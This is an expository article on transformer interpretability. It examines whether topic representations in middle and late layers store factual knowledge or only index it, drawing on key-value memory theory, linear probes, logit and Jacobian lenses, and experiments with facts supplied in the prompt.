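# Topic representations in the middle and late layers of transformers: do they store knowledge or only index it?

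## The claim and the terms needed to test it

After a page of astronomy, a language model tends to complete "Mercury is a" with "planet". After a page of chemistry, the same model is more likely to continue with "metal". Both completions are true, and only the preceding text differs. This is an example of topic priming, a rise in the probability of words or facts from one subject area. Earlier context, further training, or a vector that an experimenter adds to the model's internal activity can cause it.

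In one account of topic priming, a model builds up a representation of a text's subject as it processes the text, and in the middle and late layers this representation only selects among facts the model learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large body of text. The topic would then work like the index of a book, which leads a reader to the right page but adds nothing to its contents. This account combines ideas from several lines of research and does not come from any single paper.

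### The parts of a transformer

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers and computes a probability for every token that could come next.

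*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the "residual stream". Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

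Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: it takes something from the residual stream of one token and adds it to that of another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), also known as the feed-forward part, acts on one position at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the whole step as an addition:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

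Here hₗ is the residual stream at one position after layer l, aₗ is what attention adds to it in that layer, and mₗ is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, the output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

In the example, the model makes its prediction at the last position, which holds the word "a". The page of astronomy occupies earlier positions, so it can affect the prediction only through attention.

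Training sets the model's weights, which hold its pretrained knowledge and stay fixed while the model processes a prompt. The activations, which include the residual stream, are different for every text. A topic representation is the part of the activations that reflects a text's subject area, and it lasts only as long as the text does. A page of astronomy in the prompt therefore changes only the vectors on which the weights act, which makes the index account plausible. This does not settle the question, because activations can carry content too. For example, if the prompt contains the sentence "Mercury is a vorn", attention can copy the invented word from its position in the prompt.

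Models differ in their number of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, a layer's number divided by the total. "Middle" means a relative depth of about 0.33 to 0.67, and "late" means anything above that. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers, the middle runs from about layer 32 to layer 64.

### Storing and indexing

Memory researchers have long distinguished between storing and indexing. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) describes systems that keep two representations of each item, a key used to find the item and a value that holds the content to be retrieved. To recall an item, the system compares a query with every key and returns a combination of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. The paper also uses the example of a book, whose alphabetical index helps a reader find a subject but contains no information about what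 the subject means.

Keys and values can look quite different because they serve different purposes. Gershman and colleagues trained a memory whose keys and values had two numbers each to return the right description for each of two classes of item. The keys of the two classes moved into opposite quadrants, which made them easy to tell apart, while the values converged to the descriptions themselves. A pattern that cleanly separates astronomy from chemistry may therefore work well as a key without containing any facts about astronomy.

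A component of a transformer stores an answer if it holds the answer's content. It indexes an answer if it holds what the model needs to find that content elsewhere. Strictly speaking, a topic representation is part of the query, since it is in the residual stream and the model matches it against keys in the weights. Both the query and the keys count as indexing because they help the model find the answer but don't contain it.

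A single layer can both store knowledge and index it. Meng and colleagues treat the first of an MLP's two matrices as the source of the key and the second as the memory that returns the value, and they and others have experimental support for this view. Asking whether the middle layers store or index is therefore too coarse, because a layer's weights may store facts while the topic representation passing through that layer only helps to find them.

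### A memory in one matrix

The simplest key-value memory is a single matrix, which Meng and colleagues trace to work by Kohonen and by Anderson in 1972. It is known as a linear associative memory:

W = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

Each term pairs one value vector vᵢ with one key vector kᵢ, and the matrix is the sum of all the pairs. Multiplying W by a query q gives

W q = Σᵢ (kᵢ · q) vᵢ

The dot product kᵢ · q measures how well the query matches key i. If all keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a query equal to k₁ returns exactly v₁, a query equal to k₁ + k₂ returns v₁ + v₂, and a query at right angles to every key returns zero.

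Real keys are more crowded than this. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) point out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that a space of d dimensions has room for only d vectors at right angles to each other, so a memory with more than d associations will return blends of several values. Some error is tolerable, however, and random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) describes work that uses random vectors to store more associations than there are dimensions.

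There is also reason to expect matrices of this form inside a trained network. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) shows that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, turns a single matrix between fixed token vectors into a weighted sum of such pairs, plus a remnant of its random starting values. Gershman and colleagues report a related theorem for linear layers in general. After training, a linear layer gives the same outputs as its starting weights plus a memory formed entirely during training, whose keys are the training inputs and whose values are the error signals at each training step.

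### The Mercury example in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose training has tied the key for "Mercury" to "planet" with a strength of 1.0 and to "metal" with a strength of 1.2. It has also tied the key for astronomy to "planet" and the key for chemistry to "metal", each with a strength of 2.0. A third candidate is the made-up word "vorn". No association in W leads to it, and the rest of the network gives it a score of −8. The example leaves out all other words.

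With "Mercury" alone as the query, the probability of "planet" is e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^1.2), or 2.72 / (2.72 + 3.32), which is 0.45. The term for "vorn" is too small to matter. Adding a topic vector for astronomy raises the score of "planet" by 2.0, from 1.0 to 3.0, and its probability becomes 20.09 / (20.09 + 3.32), or 0.86.

| Added to the query or the stream | Score of "planet" | Score of "metal" | Score of "vorn" | P("planet") | P("metal") | P("vorn") |
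|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 1.2 | −8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00006 |
| Astronomy | 3.0 | 1.2 | −8 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.00001 |
| Chemistry | 1.0 | 3.2 | −8 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00001 |
| A vector that points at "vorn" | 1.0 | 1.2 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The topic greatly raises the score of "planet" but leaves the score of "vorn" unchanged, so the probability of "vorn" falls, as the probabilities must add up to one. A topic vector ten times as strong would add 20 to the score of "planet" and still leave "vorn" at −8, because the topic matches no stored association that leads to "vorn".

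"Mercury" is a favourable case because its two answers start almost level. For "Copper is a", "metal" scores 3 and "planet" scores −3. The astronomy vector again adds 2.0 to the score for "planet", which raises its probability about sevenfold, from 0.0025 to 0.018, but "metal" is still the answer. The rise has nothing to do with copper. It reflects co-occurrence knowledge, a learned tendency for words to appear together whatever relation the sentence asserts. If we measure only word probabilities, we can easily mistake co-occurrence knowledge for the recall of a fact.

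A linear memory can do no better than this because, as Bietti and colleagues note, its response to a sum of two vectors is always the sum of its responses to each. It therefore cannot store an answer specific to the combination of "Mercury" and astronomy. MLPs in real transformers include a non-linear step, so they may well store an association that is activated only when subject and topic are both present. This would be selection in a stronger sense, though the answer would still have to be in the weights beforehand.

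Small language models show behaviour of this kind. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and it answered "Paris". When they put the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" in front, it answered "Chicago", although the added sentence is true and gives no reason to change the answer. The model might have copied "Chicago" from the prompt, but they also found that a related word can be enough, such as "France" when the false answer is "French". They suggest that the models behave like an associative memory, with words in the context serving as clues.

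The last row of the table is the exception. Every token has its own direction in the output layer, and adding a vector along the direction for "vorn" raises the score of "vorn", here by 12. The residual stream carries this vector to the output layer, so W isn't needed. If the stored values span the whole space, a carefully chosen query can also produce any vector through W, including the one for "vorn". In both cases, the information about which word to produce comes from whoever built the vector. The claim that added vectors only select is therefore false for activations in general, and has to be limited to the topic representations that models form themselves, or to vectors made from them.

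Jumle (2026) gives a practical example in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*. He recorded the change that a statement such as "My dog's name is Pepper" causes in the late layers of two Qwen3.5 models. He then stored it in a key-value matrix of the kind above and added it back in a later conversation that did not contain the statement. The stored vector pointed at the word "Pepper". When the vector was strong and the larger model was asked for the dog's name, it repeated "Pepper" over and over, so information specific to that user had carried over, but in a form that was hardly usable.

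### Three claims in one

The account of topic priming contains three separate claims.

Location is the claim that topic acts in the middle and late layers. It concerns only where the influence takes effect, so it could also be true of a vector that carries new content. For example, Jumle added the "Pepper" vector in late layers, and it supplied a word that the later conversation did not contain.

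Selection is the claim that topic changes which stored associations the model recalls. This could happen at any depth. If the first few layers identified "Mercury" as the planet, topic would still select among stored facts, but the claim about location would be wrong. Topic might also do more than select. For example, a representation might favour known facts about planets and also supply an unfamiliar one.

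The third claim, no new content, is that a topic representation cannot supply facts absent from pretraining, such as the capital of an invented country. The claim would hold even if topic did not select facts or affect them in any other way, and only made the model's sentences longer or more formal.

Each of the three therefore needs its own evidence. This matters most for methods that read a single layer, such as linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations) and the logit lens (the model's output layer applied to an earlier layer's activations), which mainly provide evidence about location.

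### Three tests

The test needs content that is new to the model, and a wrong answer before the experiment is only weak evidence of that. Gershman and colleagues argue that failures of human memory come mostly from failed retrieval, and that people often recover a "lost" memory when they get a better cue. A model may likewise fail on one wording of a question and succeed on another. Invented people and places avoid this problem, since pretraining cannot have covered them. The fact must be new, but its words can be familiar. "Mercury is a fruit" consists of common words, but no sensible training text asserts it. After a page on botany, though, a model might give "fruit" a higher probability simply because botany and fruit go together, and the output would look new although no new fact had entered the model.

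A model that has taken in the claim that Mercury is a fruit should also be able to use it as a premise, and so change its answer when someone asks whether Mercury grows on trees. Jumle ran a simple version of this test with balanced yes/no questions such as "Is my dog called Pepper?" and "Is my dog called Max?". Without the fact, the models answered "No" every time, for an accuracy of 0.50. With the fact in the prompt, they reached 0.94. The stored vector never raised accuracy above 0.50 at any strength on either model, even though it could make the models produce the name.

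If a component stores an answer, removing the component should remove the answer. But removing an index can also make an answer unreachable, so the loss alone doesn't prove that the component stored it. Gershman and colleagues discuss an experiment in which rats learned to expect a shock in one place. A day later the rats froze only in that place, but after a week they froze elsewhere too. A short return to the original place restored the distinction, except in rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that Gershman and colleagues believe holds keys for reaching memories. On their reading, the damage removed the means of reaching one specific memory, while its content was in another part of the brain.

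In the Mercury example, the model can also give the right answer after the fact about Mercury is gone. If we delete the association between "Mercury" and "planet" from W but keep the astronomy vector, "planet" still scores 2.0 against 1.2 for "metal", a probability of 0.69. Removing the astronomy vector as well lowers that probability to 0.23. An experimenter who removes a component should therefore ask for the same fact in several ways, with the topic present and absent, before deciding what the component held.

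## In which layers a text's topic can be read

A reader can often guess a text's topic from an unordered list of its words, such as "orbit", "crater" and "telescope" for astronomy. A transformer starts from something like this list, because each token enters the first layer as an embedding, a vector that is the same for that token in every text. If the embeddings already group words by topic, then topic is present before the first layer, and the location claim cannot mean that topic exists only in the middle and late layers.

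### Topic in the embeddings

Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, proved that embeddings alone can be enough to encode topics. Their text comes from a topic model with a fixed number of topics, each with v words that belong to no other topic. The topic model generates a document by picking a few topics and drawing every word at random from their vocabularies, so word order carries no information.

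The model learns by filling in gaps, like BERT, an older type of language model that reads a whole text at once. Training selects 15% of the words, replaces most of these with a blank, swaps 10% of them for random words and leaves another 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original words.

For the proof, Li and colleagues cut the transformer down to a single attention layer with no residual stream and no MLP. They fixed attention to be uniform, so each position receives the plain average of all positions. Training can change only the embeddings, which the model uses both to take in the document and to score candidates for a gap. The score of candidate word i is

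sᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ eᵢ · e(wₙ) + b

Here wₙ is the nth of the document's N words, e(wₙ) is its embedding, eᵢ is the candidate's embedding, and b is a constant that cancels out the random swaps. A document word raises a candidate's score if their embeddings have a large dot product.

The theorem describes the embeddings that minimise the squared error. Add up the dot products of word i with all words of its own topic, and do the same for any other topic. The first sum is larger by

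c = 1 / (1 − (1 − p_c) p_m)

where p_m is the share of words that the procedure selects (0.15) and p_c is the share of those that it leaves unchanged (0.10). This gives c = 1/0.865, or about 1.16. With ten words per topic, the average dot product within a topic is therefore 0.116 higher than the average across topics.

The constant, 1.16, corrects for the gaps. In a document on two topics of ten words each, each word has a true probability of 0.05. The procedure leaves only 86.5% of the original words in place, so each word's share of the text falls to about 0.043. Multiplying by the constant restores it to 0.05. In the simplest solution, words from absent topics score zero, so the model reproduces the document's mixture of topics exactly with one round of averaging.

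The theorem covers only averages, and the average for a topic includes each word's product with itself. Embeddings that are all at right angles to each other therefore also satisfy it, even though they don't place different words from the same topic closer together. This solution works because the proof assumes infinitely long documents, in which every word of a chosen topic already appears.

Li and colleagues used a statistical topic model to sort the vocabulary of Wikipedia into 100 topics, keeping only one topic for each word. They then compared pairs of different words in models with ordinary pretraining. In BERT, the average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) was 1.21 times as high for words of the same topic as for words of different topics. The ratio was 6.44 in RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and 1.00 in a BERT with random weights.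 When they put four times as many words into each topic, which let in more ambiguous ones, the pretrained BERT's ratio fell to 1.11.

Topic does not have to be in the embeddings, however. When Li and colleagues fixed the embeddings so that no two were similar, the matrix that determines what attention passes on learned the topics instead. Because their model has only one layer, the theorem shows that topic doesn't require depth, but it doesn't show where a deep model represents it. It also doesn't cover words like "Mercury", which belong to two topics and whose embeddings can't determine which one the text is about.

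### From the first layer to the last in BERT

A deep model's later layers might lose the topic information in its embeddings. In *Topic Aware Probing*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024) looked for this information in each of the twelve layers of BERT and RoBERTa. They grouped sentences into topics by the words that tend to occur together, then trained a small neural network, called a probe, on sentences from one topic to do a task other than naming the topic. They tested the probe on new sentences from the same topic and on sentences from the other topics. A probe that relies on topic should do worse when the topic changes, so the gap between the two scores measures how much its success depended on topic.

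They first checked the method on the task of deciding whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. Topic should be useless there, because a swap doesn't change which words the sentence contains. The main task was to decide whether a phrase such as "blow the whistle" is an idiom or meant literally, where the surrounding topic is a good clue. As a topic baseline, they averaged word vectors over each sentence, using GloVe vectors, which are made from counts of which words occur together. The scores below run from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect, and gaps between scores were calculated before rounding.

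| Vectors averaged over the sentence | Swapped words, same topic | Idioms, same topic | Idioms, other topics | Gap for idioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| BERT, first layer | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| BERT, eighth layer | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| BERT, last layer | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa, first layer | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| RoBERTa, tenth layer | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.10 |

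Much like GloVe, BERT's first layer helps with idioms but is almost useless for word order. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher conclude that it mainly encodes topic. RoBERTa's first layer already contains some information about word order. In both models, scores on the idiom task rise towards the later layers, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar topics changes little. The later layers therefore seem to keep the topic signal and add other information, perhaps about syntax. The gap was also fairly stable across layers in eight further tasks.

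The conclusion about the first layer was reached by elimination, but a layer that recorded only which words a sentence contains, without grouping them by subject, would also fail to detect swapped words. Part of the idiom gap may come from overlap between training and test data. Sentences with the same expression tended to fall into the same topic, so a probe tested on its own topic was tested on more expressions from its training data. With only 2,566 sentences, the scores also varied widely from run to run. The study is better evidence that topic information persists through the layers than of how much each layer contains.

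*Enhancing BERTopic with Intermediate Layer Representations* (Koterwa and Świtała, 2025) compares layers more directly. BERTopic is a program that turns documents into vectors, groups similar vectors, and lists each group's typical words as a topic. It normally makes each vector by averaging the last layer of an encoder, a model of BERT's general type. Koterwa and Świtała tried other layers and other ways of condensing a text into one vector. They scored the resulting topics for coherence, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when a topic's words often occur together.

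On transcripts of United Nations debates, the averaged embeddings reached a coherence of 0.070, against 0.035 for the averaged last layer. On newsgroup posts the two were nearly equal, at 0.144 and 0.141. The embeddings' lead depended partly on common words such as "the" and "of". After Koterwa and Świtała removed these, the embeddings still beat the last layer on the debates (0.161 against 0.144) but did worse on Donald Trump's tweets (0.046 against 0.067). The tweets averaged only 16 words, so each average combined few word vectors. Coherence also somewhat favours embeddings, because it measures word co-occurrence, which is also what embeddings learn topic from. The comparison included no single middle layer, so it doesn't show how the middle layers compare with the embeddings or the last layer.

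In one of their less successful settings, they used the vector of a special marker at the start of every document instead of averaging over the text. At the embedding level this vector is the same for every document, so it contains nothing about the document's subject, and coherence on the debates was −0.038. At the last layer coherence reached 0.040, slightly better than with the average over all words, because attention had by then brought information about the text to the marker's position.

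Whether an experimenter averages over all positions or reads a single one affects how we should interpret most layer-by-layer results. Averaging combines the topics of individual words outside the network, which the model would otherwise have to do with attention, so the text's topic looks readable from the earliest layers. At a single position, the topic of the rest of the text becomes readable only after attention has moved that information there.

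### Results from generative models

Generative models make that distinction more important. In BERT, attention runs in both directions, so every position can draw on the whole text. In a generative model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can draw on the whole text. The finding about embeddings probably carries over, because generative models also begin with one vector per token and learn from words that occur together. There is less reason to expect the same layer numbers. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) notes that most layer-by-layer studies have used older models, often BERT, and that these models may not resemble current ones.

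Bogdan tested two generative Llama models from Meta, one with 3 billion parameters and 28 layers and one with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. He gave them very short texts and trained linear classifiers and regressions on the activations of each layer. For single objects, such as "An apple", they had to predict properties that people had listed, such as whether the object is edible. For pairs, they had to predict how closely two objects are related, whether an animal would eat a given food, or how likely people thought an object was to appear in a certain scene, such as a tractor on a farm. He also tested analogies between four objects.

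| What the probe recovered | Model | Layers with the highest accuracy | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of one object | 3B | 2–7 | 0.07–0.25 |
| Relation between two objects | 3B | 8–12 | 0.29–0.43 |
| Analogy between four objects | 3B | 10–15 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Relations and analogies, first peak | 70B | 12–16 | 0.15–0.20 |
| Relations and analogies, second peak | 70B | 25–33 | 0.31–0.41 |

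These test topic at best indirectly. The closest is whether a tractor belongs on a farm, because the answer depends on which things go together. This was most readable at layer 11 of the smaller model. The properties of single objects were most readable a few layers above the embeddings. Bogdan suggests that the model may need those layers to combine the tokens of words that are split into several.

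He then added the same filler of about 100 words after each short text and read the activations at the filler's last word. The classifiers could still recover facts about the opening words well above chance, but the best layers were deeper than before. Filler placed before the text had almost no effect, so the shift comes from reading at a distance, not from the length of the text. In the 70B model, the residual stream represented the relations in the opening words best around layer 35, a relative depth of 0.44. A simple explanation is that the model first works out the relation at the words themselves, and later layers carry the result forward.

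The double peak in the 70B model may have a related cause. The dip between the peaks falls where information about the buried texts is rising, and the second peak is close to where that information is strongest. Bogdan suggests that the model may have two hierarchies, one for short stretches of text and a second that builds on it to represent the wider context. Alternatively, it may use information from the whole text to revise what it first computed locally. He calls both explanations speculative. The evidence is that accuracy curves from different experiments line up, and he did not intervene on the layers to see what they do. The 70B model was also instruction-tuned, so its size may not be the only reason for the second peak.

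Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested newer models on longer and more varied texts. They trained linear probes at eight points within each layer of nine generative models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Their 24 classification tasks cover 31 languages. Many involve identifying the subject of a text, such as an encyclopaedia entry, a tweet, or a news article in Swahili or Nepali. Others involve sentiment, sarcasm or grammar.

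Averaged over the tasks, the best layer for probing was at a relative depth of about 0.7 in the Qwen3 models and near 0.5 in the Llama3 and Gemma3 models. The best point within the layer was nearly always the second normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before the MLP receives it. Probing this point at a depth of 0.6 was on average 2.4 percentage points more accurate than probing the residual stream after the last layer. Probing the residual stream itself at 0.6 raised accuracy by only about half a point, and in the smallest Llama model it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

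These figures support the view that topic is easiest to read in the middle of the network, with two reservations. The averages combine topic with sentiment and other properties, so 0.5 to 0.7 is not a measured depth for topic alone. The differences are also small. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy was 62.8% at the best point and 59.9% at the end of the network, so most of what the probes could use was still there in the last layer. Normalisation brings in nothing from other positions, so its advantage over the stream it rescales must come from making the numbers easier for a linear probe to use. A peak in accuracy can therefore reflect the format of the information as well as its presence, and neither shows whether the model uses it.

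### Single words, whole passages and questions

The location claim has a different answer for each of three things that people call topic.

The subject area of single words can be read before the middle layers. Embeddings in BERT-type models already group words by subject, and in the smaller Llama the properties of single objects are most readable in the first quarter of the network. Ambiguous words such as "Mercury" are an exception, because the model needs context to separate their meanings. Bogdan's results for pairs suggest that this separation may happen a little deeper, but he did not test ambiguous words.

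It is harder to identify the layers in which the subject of a whole passage can be read. If we average the representations of all its words, the subject is readable to some degree at every layer, from the embeddings to the last. The gains that Odonnat and colleagues found at intermediate depth suggest that generative models make it somewhat easier to read there. At a single later position, the subject is readable only after attention has carried it there, and the filler experiments suggest that this happens in deeper layers than those that represent the same words locally. We can tentatively say that a passage's subject is most readable in the middle layers of generative models, but it is also present in earlier layers.

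The domain of a question is the field its answer belongs to, which may differ from the subject of the passage. Suppose a page about banking ends with "Which planet is the largest?" The question's domain is astronomy, but an average over all positions would mostly reflect banking. A probe could also identify astronomy in the earliest layers from the word "planet" alone. To find where a model represents the domain of the question as a whole, an experimenter would need to use questions whose individual words do not reveal the domain and read the last position, where the model begins its answer. None of these five studies did this, so the location claim remains untested for questions.

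## What a layer-by-layer probe can and cannot prove

Most evidence on where topic is readable comes from linear probes. Researchers also examine layers with several other methods, and the results often differ because each method relies on a different assumption about how a layer encodes information.

### Linear probes and usable information

To train a linear probe, an experimenter collects prompts with a known value of some property, runs the model on each one, and saves the residual stream h at one position in one layer. For a numerical property, the probe is

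ŷ = w · h + b

Training adjusts the weight vector w and the constant b until ŷ comes close to the true value. To predict a category, the probe uses one weight vector and one constant per category, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The experimenter trains a separate probe for each layer and compares how well the probes predict on prompts outside the training set.

The method assumes that the property varies along a straight line in activation space, and that a good score reflects what is in the layer rather than what the probe learned from the labels. The second assumption is risky because activations have many dimensions. The residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B is a list of 8,192 numbers, and a linear probe can almost always fit 50 such lists to any 50 target values, even random ones.

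Accuracy can also hide differences between layers. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, therefore measured usable information, the amount that a limited type of classifier gains from a layer:

I(R → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

Here Y is the correct category and R is the activation. H(Y) is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the best classifier without access to R assigns to Y. H(Y | R) is the same average for the best classifier that receives R. Ju and colleagues allowed only linear classifiers.

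With four equally common categories, a classifier without the activation gives each a probability of 0.25, so H(Y) is 2 bits. Suppose the activations of one layer let a classifier give the correct category a probability of 0.6 every time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.74 bits, and the usable information is 1.26 bits. If the probability is 0.99 in another layer, the usable information is 1.99 bits. Accuracy is 100% in both layers, so only the usable information shows the difference between them.

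### Three lenses

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to layer ℓ, without labels or training:

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

W_U is the output matrix, which has one row for each token, and norm is the rescaling that normally comes before it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that applying both at layer ℓ assumes the layer already represents a concept along the direction it will have at the output.

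The tuned lens relaxes this assumption by first translating each layer's activations with a trained matrix A_ℓ and a trained vector b_ℓ:

softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) describes the usual training objective as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final probabilities and those of the lens, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The tuned lens therefore learns to predict the model's final output, which may differ from what the layer has computed so far.

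Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which measures influence instead. A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t alters the final layer at that position and at later ones. For very small changes, the effect is proportional to the change, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over starting positions t, affected positions t′ and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

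J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

They then replace all layers after ℓ with this one matrix:

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The highest-scoring words are those that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

The Jacobian lens assumes that one average matrix can stand in for many non-linear layers in every context. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates this matrix to the best possible linear readout and works out how the two differ when the later layers are non-linear or the activations don't follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The matrix also depends on the text used to compute the average, as Elie points out in *J-space, open models*, an informal write-up of experiments that an AI agent ran mostly by itself. Like the other two lenses, the Jacobian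 lens works mainly with single tokens, a limitation that the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists first.

An invented example shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the output layer scores "planet" by the first and "metal" by the second. A middle layer represents "planet" as (0, 3), and the later layers swap the two numbers. Without normalisation, the logit lens at the middle layer wrongly gives "metal" a probability of e³ / (e³ + 1), or 0.95. The Jacobian is the swap, so the Jacobian lens turns (0, 3) into (3, 0) and gives "planet" 0.95. A linear probe would also succeed, because labelled examples would show that the second number stands for "planet" in this layer.

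### Atomic numbers and late answers

Something similar may happen with the periodic table. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) gave Llama models prompts such as "The atomic number of Mg is", using 11 wordings for each chemical element. Linear probes trained on the last position predicted numerical properties of the elements well in the intermediate layers and again in the last layer. But when Lei and Cooper applied the logit lens to Llama-3-8B, the token "12" entered the top 50 predictions only in much later layers, after simple words such as "and". They conclude that the intermediate layers store factual knowledge but don't yet express it in words.

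The probe results are weaker evidence of storage than they appear. If the training set includes differently worded prompts about magnesium, the probe can learn from the labels to pair magnesium with 12. It can then give the correct atomic number from an activation that only identifies the element. Success on elements absent from the training set would rule this out and show that the layer arranges the elements by atomic number.

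Lei and Cooper also found that, in early and intermediate layers, a probe could read an element's group (its column in the periodic table) equally well whether the prompt was about the group or the atomic number. In later layers, the group became harder to read from prompts about the atomic number. The model may retrieve several properties at once and then drop those it doesn't need. But the same pattern could arise if the activations at first only identify the element, since a probe can learn to derive any of the element's properties from its identity.

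The study's strongest evidence is an intervention in which researchers built an activation for a missing element using its atomic number, its group, and the activations of other elements, then inserted it at layer 20 of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B. With the best constructions, more than 70% of the model's predicted atomic numbers were within 2 of the correct value. The model can therefore use this representation. The vector might already contain the number, or it might work as an approximate name for the element that later layers use to look the number up.

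The logit lens has the opposite weakness. In *MechLens*, Gao (2026) applied it to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. For each question, Gao looked for the first layer where the correct answer's first token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

| Model | Number of layers | Correct answers never in the top ten at an intermediate layer |
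|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 93.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 27.1% |

Gao also reports 26.8% for Mistral on a subset of 200 questions. He calls the pattern "late crystallization" and argues that facts remain implicit in the residual stream until the final layers make them explicit.

But the percentages include questions that the models get wrong. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 22% of the questions correctly in multiple-choice form. Many of the answers that never entered the top ten at an intermediate layer may not have entered it at the final layer either, in which case their absence isn't evidence that answers appear late. Gao's check with a tuned lens gave almost the same figure, 85.7%, but it has the same problem. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it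 will also miss answers that the model ranks low.

Mistral's multiple-choice accuracy was about 20%, close to Qwen's, so the large gap between their lens results doesn't correspond to a gap in measured knowledge. In a pilot test, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 37.3%, less than half the base model's. It seems more likely that instruction tuning changed which answers the model favours, or the format in which the middle layers represent them, than that it moved so many facts to earlier layers.

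Neither a probe nor the logit lens can show on its own where an association is stored. Suppose the association between "Mercury" and "planet" is in the weights of layer 20. A probe trained on many examples might predict "planet" at layer 10, because the activations there already identify Mercury and the topic. The logit lens might not show "planet" until layer 28, if later layers must first convert the answer into the output's format.

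### Facts that appear only in the prompt

Supplying facts in the prompt tests more directly whether upper layers can represent new content. Ju and colleagues chose 50 well-known facts and had ChatGPT write 100 passages supporting each fact and 100 supporting a false alternative. Llama 2 models received one passage and then a question, which was the same in both cases. A linear classifier was used to predict from the activations at the question whether the passage had supported the fact or the false alternative. At the last token of the question, usable information generally rose with depth, although in the largest model it fell slightly in the last few layers.

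Since the models already knew these facts, Ju and colleagues repeated the test with an invented fact, the password of a president's laptop. They generated four random ten-character passwords and 100 passages for each. The classifier had to identify which of the four passwords the passage contained, so the maximum was 2 bits. In some runs they placed irrelevant passages between the password and the question. The table gives results for the 80-layer chat model with 70 billion parameters.

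| Layers | Relative depth | Usable information, no irrelevant passages | Usable information, five irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 0.25–0.30 | 0.04 | −0.45 |
| 35–39 | 0.44–0.49 | 1.08 | −0.44 |
| 40–44 | 0.50–0.55 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| 50–54 | 0.63–0.68 | 1.87 | 1.51 |
| 75–79 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

Negative values mean the classifier did worse on new passages than it would have without the activations. Ju and colleagues interpret the losses in the middle layers as interference from the irrelevant text. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so the password didn't have to be linearly readable at this position before the second half of the network. Bogdan's experiments with filler text showed a similar shift to deeper layers.

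The upper half of the network therefore contains information that pretraining could not have supplied, but it may not contain the password itself. Two bits are enough to distinguish four passwords, whereas a random string of ten letters and digits carries about 60. The activations at the question may only indicate where the password is in the prompt, and attention can copy its characters from there as the model writes the answer. In that case, the activations would index the prompt rather than pretrained knowledge. The result also doesn't settle the claim about topic, because it concerns a fact stated in the prompt, not a topic representation.

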